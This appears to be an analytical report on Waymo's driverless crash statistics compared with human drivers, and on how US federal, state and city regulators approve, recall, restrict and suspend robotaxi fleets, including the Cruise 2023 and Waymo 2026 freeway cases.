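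Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was to blame. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. Counting only crashes that the car caused would make Waymo look safer. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes they studied. If human drivers were mainly to blame for about half of their own crashes, Waymo's advantage in that study would rise from 68% to about 90%. But the researchers had to judge blame from descriptions that Waymo wrote, so a regulator has good reason to prefer the count that ignores blame.

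### San Francisco under two benchmarks

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, wanted a comparison that didn't require guessing how many crashes people fail to report to the police. They read the description of each incident in the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the 736 incidents to the police.

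Across 50 million driverless miles in four cities up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% range 60–75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate (68–89%), close to the company's own figure.

The two analyses agree much less about San Francisco:

| Comparison in San Francisco | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
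|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| All police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues to 2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |

The human injury rate is more than five times as high in Waymo's analysis as in the IIHS one. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS rate only from 1.27 to about 1.87. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places around San Francisco, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets they used most. The analyses also cover different years, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the official mileage for the area jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error.

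Both benchmarks are defensible. Waymo's is closer to the streets where its cars drive, while IIHS's has fewer adjustable parts and anyone can rebuild it from standard government tables. Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers under either benchmark, but a 90% reduction makes them ten times safer and a 76% reduction makes them about four times safer. If a law required a tenfold improvement, the same fleet could pass or fail depending on the benchmark.

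The 35% figure is also uncertain. It is based on 25 crashes, and the range around it is about 4% to 58%.

A weakness of IIHS's method is that it depends on judging what a reasonable person would do. Teoh and colleagues describe their count as conservative, partly because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable. But police were also involved in 16% of the incidents the researchers rejected. By their percentages, police were involved in about 180 incidents, more than the 159 the researchers counted as reportable. Raising Waymo's count by the same proportion would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%. Police may also attend a scrape involving a robotaxi that they would ignore between two ordinary cars.

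### Earlier studies and insurance claims

Waymo's researchers have published the method behind the safety page in peer-reviewed journals. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles. That rate is based on only about three crashes, so the current rate of 0.67 doesn't mean the cars have become more dangerous. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles. It found the largest reduction in collisions at intersections, but in the latest figures the reduction in single-vehicle crashes is slightly larger.

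Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold another party responsible for their losses. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a later study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

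The later study also answers the objection that Waymo compares new taxis with old cars. Against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains only a little of the gap. However, the claims cover less than a tenth of Waymo's present mileage, and the study is not fully independent because Waymo was a partner in it.

### How many deaths would human drivers have caused?

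In the four cities that IIHS studied, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 times per 100 million miles, or about six times over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. At the national urban rate of 1.01 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 2.7 deaths over the same distance. The figures differ partly because the IIHS data count a fatal crash once for each vehicle, so a two-car crash that kills one person counts twice. Six is the better comparison for a fleet because its record would include any fatal crash that one of its cars was in.

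Even so, the estimate of six deaths may be too high. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If the taxis spend more of their time on slow streets than human drivers do, human drivers driving the same routes would kill fewer people.

Waymo's driverless cars were in no fatal crashes through the end of 2024. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of being in none.

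For the full 271 million miles, Waymo doesn't give a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The count can't be much above three, however, since its category of serious and fatal crashes contains only about three. If human drivers would have been in six, the evidence depends on how many of the three were fatal:

| Waymo's fatal crashes | Chance that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would do as well |
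|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Zero or one fatal crash would be strong evidence that the cars kill less often than human drivers, but three would not. If human drivers would be expected to have 2.7 fatal crashes over the same distance, a fleet that was equally dangerous would still have a 7% chance of having none. Waymo could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its number of fatal crashes, which would be useful to regulators even if the result were not statistically significant.

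The serious-injury figure is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about fatal crashes. Human drivers would have been in about ten serious or fatal crashes for each fatal one. At that ratio, Waymo's three such crashes would correspond to 0.3 fatal ones, but nobody knows whether the ratio holds for driverless cars. Three may also be an undercount, because Waymo classifies severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

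### Empty cars

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who can be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect using federal reports from all American operators. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

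Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys fell by as much as injury crashes did. An airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the seat, so this is good evidence that empty seats don't account for most of the reduction.

Injury rates per mile also understate the danger each passenger's trip creates, because they include miles driven empty. Nobody outside Waymo knows what share of its miles are empty. If half were, each mile with a passenger would require two miles of driving, and the injury rate per passenger-carrying mile would be about 1.3 per million instead of 0.67, or 64% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, so Waymo would compare more favorably with taxis than with private cars.

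### Who writes the crash reports

IIHS and Jang are independent of Waymo, but both rely on crash descriptions written by the operators, and IIHS also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. At least 18 of 241 descriptions of injury crashes omitted the injury, and at least 20 of 112 descriptions of airbag crashes omitted the airbag. These omissions matter most for studies that judge severity from descriptions.

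Waymo's own comparison mostly avoids the problem because it relies on the coded fields. The company also publishes its mileage, crash list and benchmark data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The law requires Waymo to include known injury crashes in its federal reports, but the mileage is harder to check because Waymo provides it voluntarily.

### Chosen roads, remote staff and changing software

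Waymo's results apply to the places where it operates. None of its five areas gets much snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The benchmark accounts for this by using human crashes from the same areas. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it is not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, from which California barred the driverless cars in November 2026.

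Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised two further objections in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). One concerns the remote staff who help the cars out of difficulty. "It is not autonomous driving," Reimer said. Waymo answers that remote help has always been part of the design, and that an outside audit found its program in line with industry practice. For a regulator, the crash record reflects the cars and the remote staff together, whatever the system is called. If Waymo halved the number of remote staff per car, the old record would be weaker evidence about the new service.

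Reimer also objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older miles may not reflect how its current cars drive. Waymo replies that recent driving dominates the total. The mileage supports this, since about 35% of the miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin were driven in the first half of 2026. Waymo adds that splitting the record by version would leave too little data on each.

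But a running total changes slowly when crash rates rise. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes was 82% in March 2026, after about 220 million miles, and still 82% in June, after 271 million. If the cars had crashed at the human rate during those three months, the figure would have fallen to about 66%, so that can't have happened. If their crash rate had doubled, the figure would have fallen only to about 79%, which a reader could easily attribute to chance. A regulator would learn more from a separate rate for each quarter, even with wide margins of error.

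*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, published by Abdel-Aty and Ding in 2024, compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. According to Jang, automated vehicles were less likely than human drivers to have accidents in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The study mixed driverless cars with driver-assistance systems that a person supervises, so it is weak evidence about Waymo. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'.

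### What is known about the other fleets

Self-driving car companies in the United States must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash. For example, IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes through the end of 2024 involving vehicles from Amazon's Zoox, all with a person on board to supervise. Those vehicles crashed about as often as human drivers if they had driven 2.5 million miles, but as rarely as Waymo's driverless cars if they had driven 8 million.

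Tesla's record is also hard to judge. IIHS gives no separate crash count for the company, and a count alone wouldn't be enough. Tesla would have to publish the miles its taxis drive in each city, separating those with a safety monitor in the car from those without, because a combined figure would hide how the cars perform on their own.

Even less data is available for the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. American federal reports don't cover driving in China, so neither IIHS nor Jang could include the fleets there. To compare one of these companies with human drivers, an analyst would need a full list of its injury crashes and a human crash rate for the same streets, as well as its driverless mileage.

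*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) provides a rough comparison of Waymo and Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023. It used reports to California regulators covering about a million driverless miles by Waymo in San Francisco and three-quarters of a million by Cruise. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile, even though both companies ran Level 4 taxis in the same city under the same state rules, so one company's good record is weak evidence about another's safety.

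### Which legal thresholds would Waymo meet?

Waymo's record easily passes the thresholds based on distance. It is less conclusive for those based on deaths or on an ideal driver.

| Threshold | Waymo's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California: 50,000 test miles at each stage | About 150 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles | Met |
| German ethics commission: less harm than human driving | 82% fewer injury crashes, with large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists | Met for injuries |
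| EU footnote: one death in 10 million hours | About 13.6 million hours, at 20 miles per hour | Not yet provable |
| UN, UK and China: a careful, attentive driver | No measured crash rate for such drivers | Unresolved |
| Families for Safe Streets' proposal: a tenth of human rates | 18% of the human rate for injury crashes, 5% for serious ones | Not met for injuries |

Proof of the EU figure would take 30 million hours without a death, more than twice Waymo's present total.

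To beat Waymo's record, a careful driver would have to avoid more than 82% of the average driver's injury crashes, including those that other people cause. That is a demanding standard, but without a measured crash rate for careful drivers, a regulator can't rule out that they meet it. Reimer wants more than parity in any case, and told Sataua that expanding the service would require the cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

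IIHS's figures for cyclists are a reason to check each group of road users separately. They put Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists 19% above the human rate, but the estimate is based on three crashes and its range runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record is much better evidence, with 9 injury crashes where the human rate would predict 65. A regulator who had applied a separate cyclist limit at the end of 2024 would have had almost no data to judge by.

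### Could a newcomer use this record?

A company applying for its first permit can't use Waymo's driving record as evidence about its own cars. Waymo couldn't have met a statistical threshold either when California's utilities commission approved its expanded taxi service in August 2023. IIHS counted six police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco in all of 2023, over 2.46 million miles. That is 2.44 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.72 for human drivers. Six crashes were too few for the commission to tell whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers.

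A new company can reuse an existing benchmark. Waymo and IIHS have both worked out human crash rates for particular cities, and a regulator could adopt either set before the company's first car arrives, so that the company couldn't later choose whichever made it look safer. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A new fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers by that measure.

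A regulator could instead hold the newcomer to Waymo's rate of 0.67, on the principle that a new system must be at least as good as the existing one. That would take about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash. A hundred taxis driving 20 hours a day at 20 miles per hour could cover that distance in about four months, but they would first need permission to drive that much.

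## How do regulators control fleets already on the road?

Once a fleet is running, a regulator can press for repairs, restrict where and when the cars drive, or stop them. The United States relies heavily on these powers because no federal official has to judge how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives before the public rides in cars that use it. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over how they drove around school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones, and in all three cases the first fix did not end the problem.

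### What federal law checks before launch

Carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags but include no driving test for an automated driving system. A company that installs such a system in an ordinary, compliant car therefore needs no federal approval to run the car as a taxi. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

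A car without a steering wheel or pedals is different, because some standards assume that a person will be driving. Its maker needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The law requires NHTSA to find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of vehicle safety law. One of four further grounds must also apply:

- The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.
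- The exemption helps to develop a new safety feature that is at least as protective as the standard.
- The exemption helps to develop a low-emission vehicle and doesn't unreasonably lower its safety.
- Meeting the standard would cause the company substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.

Under the first three grounds, NHTSA compares the vehicle with one that meets the standards, not with a human driver. It can consider the quality of the driving when it weighs the public interest, and it can attach conditions, but the law sets no maximum crash rate. The low-emission ground is the easiest of the three for an electric taxi to meet. NHTSA used it in 2020 for Nuro's small delivery vehicle.

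On July 30, 2026, NHTSA cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, provided it also gets state and local approval. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that there was "no data behind the promises", according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Except in hardship cases, such an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 a year.

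NHTSA is also rewriting its standards. In June 2026, it proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. This makes sense for a car that nobody will drive, but each such change gives manufacturers one less reason to request an exemption, and NHTSA must review a driverless car before launch only when they request one.

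### Crash reports and recalls

After launch, NHTSA relies on a standing order that requires companies to report crashes if the automated driving system was running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Under the 2025 version, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. The order does not require them to report near misses, such as when a self-driving taxi drives into a closed lane full of road workers but hits nobody.

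Regulators can use recalls to address safety defects in vehicles already on the road. When a company decides that its vehicles have such a defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy. NHTSA can also open its own investigation and order a recall if the company refuses. Since Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, its recalls are often software updates that passengers never notice.

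The school-bus recall followed the usual sequence. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, so the software sometimes treated its own car as an obstruction when it was waiting behind a school bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

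Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Police issued 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and Waymo updated every car between November 5 and 17. Its safety board decided on a recall on December 2, so the recall recorded a repair that Waymo had finished two weeks earlier.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

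Waymo's recall filing gives the number of citations but not the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered. Twelve violations in 1,000 encounters would be far worse than twelve in a million. The number of encounters would also show whether a fix works. By the zero-failure formula, the cars would need 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that they illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. If 3,000 taxis each encountered one stopped bus per school day, they would reach 30,000 encounters in two weeks.

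The flood recall followed a similar course. On faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by April 20, 2026, according to NHTSA. A month later, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

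### States that ask for little and cities that want more

States decide whether to add their own checks. Arizona and Texas mostly ask companies to declare, for example, that their cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the automated driving system fails, and to provide a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. Unlike California, neither state sets a minimum test distance, but both can act once cars are on the road. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in 2018 after one of its cars, with a safety driver on board, killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

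This approach has produced useful evidence, since Waymo has driven more driverless miles in Phoenix than anywhere else. It also means a city may have no say in when driverless cars arrive. Texas, for example, has barred its cities from making their own rules for automated driving since 2017.

In spring 2026, Minnesota lawmakers of both parties agreed that the state needed rules, but not on what the rules should be. Minneapolis then tried to write its own. MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) describes an ordinance that would have required a licensed human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless rideshare car from October 2027. The council passed it on October 1, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On October 15, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council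 fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

Supporters wanted to protect rideshare drivers' jobs as well as public safety. Frey called the ordinance a back-door ban and wanted the state to take the lead. The ordinance was clearly flawed as a safety rule because no company could have earned the right to remove the monitor, however strong its evidence of safety. It is also unclear whether Minnesota cities can legally regulate the cars at all. St. Paul's council moved more slowly, asking its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

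Congress could settle how power is divided between federal and state regulators. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require companies to prepare a safety case, raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year, and override state rules on how an ADS performs. States would keep their traffic laws, so courts might have to decide whether an order like California's freeway ban regulates traffic or the ADS. A House subcommittee approved the bill in February 2026, but the full committee and both chambers still had to vote. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a 2025 House bill, would override state rules that stop driverless trucks from crossing state lines.

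### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise's fleet had driven millions of miles by then. Human drivers in the United States have an injury crash about once every 2 million miles, so this one crash would not have put Cruise over a limit based on the human rate. A human driver had also started it. The crash was so alarming because the car moved again with a person underneath. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so any of them might have done the same.

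The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video Cruise presented the next day ended when the taxi first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

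The second ground matters because a regulator gets most of its evidence from the company. If Cruise had left out the worst part of one crash, the DMV had reason to doubt its other reports. Steven Shladover, a retired Berkeley engineer, writes in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that a later internal review found serious problems with Cruise's safety culture. The company had no chief safety officer and no effective safety management system, and a regulator could have checked for both before the crash.

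### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo's problem with freeway work zones developed over seven months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists at least 13 occasions in the spring of 2026 when Waymo cars drove into them. One car did so in Phoenix on April 11 and five on April 19, after passing signs that the ramp was closed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. These 13 entries happened on three days because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure.

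Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software between June 16 and 29, and began to return on June 25. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, followed by three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Two episodes drew the most attention. On November 5, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

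On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrective steps had not prevented new incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its taxis kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

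| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the DMV had seen | One pedestrian dragged under a car | Repeated entries into work zones |
| Injuries | One, serious | None reported |
| Earlier fix for the same fault | No | Yes, in June 2026 |
| Complaint about the company's disclosure | Yes | None in the DMV's published reasons |
| Response | All driverless operation suspended | Freeways closed to driverless cars |

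Waymo's good injury record, which covers only surface streets, didn't change the outcome. The DMV could close freeways to Waymo and leave its city service alone without contradicting that record.

### Does a good average excuse a repeatable fault?

This question is harder on city streets, because a good average safety record there does include the effects of the fault. Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses on the same kinds of streets where they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

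One view is that regulators should decide whether to stop a fleet by comparing the total harm either way. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its taxis. If a regulator stopped a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month, and people made the same trips in ordinary cars, there would be about 31 more injury crashes each month. The school-bus fault would have to be very dangerous to outweigh that. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and people don't propose banning all human drivers in response.

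The opposite answer is that a good overall record doesn't excuse a particular fault, because the benefit and the danger fall on different people. A child getting off a school bus gains little from the safety of taxi passengers. The company also knows about the fault and can do something about it, unlike the scattered mistakes of millions of drivers. A driver with a spotless record still gets a ticket for illegally passing a school bus, and recall law likewise concerns the risk from a particular defect, whatever the vehicle's overall record. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

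An average injury rate is also too slow to reveal some dangers. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 24 times in 2026 without hurting anyone, so those entries added no injuries to the company's rate. Even if each entry had a 1-in-50 chance of killing a worker, there would be a 62% chance of no deaths in 24 entries.

The two answers are easier to reconcile when the regulator can restrict the cars without stopping them. The good average is a strong argument against shutting down the whole fleet, but it does little to show whether the cars should keep driving in the one place where they repeat a dangerous mistake. Faults that could appear on any street, as with Cruise, are harder to handle because restricting where or when the cars drive would not remove them.

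### Limits on fleet size, place, speed and weather

California's April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. The right restriction depends on what has gone wrong. Barring the cars from certain roads works if the problem is specific to those roads, as with the freeway work zones. A weather limit suits flooding, though Waymo's experience suggests that the limit needs a wide safety margin. Lower speeds help if the cars detect people late.

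Regulators can make a company run fewer cars, but this is a crude remedy. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the California DMV had the company halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. This exposed fewer people to the cars but didn't make any single trip safer, and less than two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. A taxi that can't use the freeway takes city streets. In Texas, human drivers crash about twice as often per mile on undivided roads with four or more lanes as on urban interstates. The freeway ban could therefore protect road workers but increase total crashes. The DMV could check by asking Waymo for its crash rates on both kinds of road.

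Other tools apply to single incidents. Under the same rules, police can send the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation, because there is no driver to ticket. Emergency officials can also electronically close an area to driverless cars, and the California DMV requires companies to direct their fleets out of it within two minutes. If the cars stay, the company can face restrictions or suspension.

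### Automatic triggers

The DMV decides case by case when to use these powers. Under fixed limits like those San Francisco's transportation authority asked for, companies would know the consequences in advance, and officials would find it harder to ignore a bad record for political reasons.

A rule that restricts fleets based on their crash rates has to allow for chance. Suppose a fleet averages three injury crashes a month in one city, and regulators restrict it after any month with eight or more. If the fleet's underlying crash rate stayed the same, chance alone would trigger the restriction about once in seven years. If a software update doubled the rate, it would take about four months on average before a month reached the threshold. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but would penalize more companies for bad luck.

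Rules based on crashes would not have covered Waymo's work-zone incidents, since nobody crashed. Penalty points for traffic violations could, but they are hard to apply to a fleet. California can suspend a person's license after four points in a year. If the whole fleet counted as one driver, Waymo could lose its license over a handful of mistakes in 100 million miles. If the allowance grew with mileage, the company would almost never lose its license. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo's fleet drives about as far in a year as 13,600 average Americans, which would allow it more than 54,000 points.

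Regulators would do better to count how often a fault recurs after the company has reported it fixed. A federal rule could, for example, bar a fleet from the relevant roads or conditions after the third recurrence. By Rivers's dates, at least four of Waymo's closed-lane incidents happened between October 1 and November 4, so this rule would have taken Waymo off freeways before three of its cars drove into the closure on Route 101.

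However, an automatic penalty discourages companies from looking for faults. Waymo found the first school-bus violation through its own monitoring, and police had issued no citation for it. A company that expected to lose part of its service after three such discoveries might search less carefully. A regulator can reduce this temptation by collecting some of the data itself, through police notices and reports from road crews, and by punishing concealment more severely than the fault.

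### What a suspended company must show

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will then decide whether the fix is good enough, but it has published no pass mark or timetable. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for its 4,488 recalled cars.

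The DMV has good reason to ask for more than a description of new software, because the June update failed. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can count how many closures the cars encounter and how many they would have entered. Waymo would need 3,000 closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Some of these could be simulated or staged on a track, if the DMV chose the layouts. All 3,000 should be different, since several cars in a row can make the same mistake at one closure.

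A pass mark of one entry per 1,000 closures might still be too lenient. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a week, it would enter about one a week, roughly half the autumn rate. The DMV would have to calculate the pass mark from the number of entries it could accept in a year, so it would need to know how many closures the cars meet.

Cruise could fix the pullover routine with better software, but no driving test could show that the company would be candid about the next crash. To check the company's account, a regulator would need direct access to the cars' video and logs, or an outside auditor who could get them without asking the company's managers. The DMV set no time limit on Cruise's suspension. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024, before any driverless service had returned to San Francisco.
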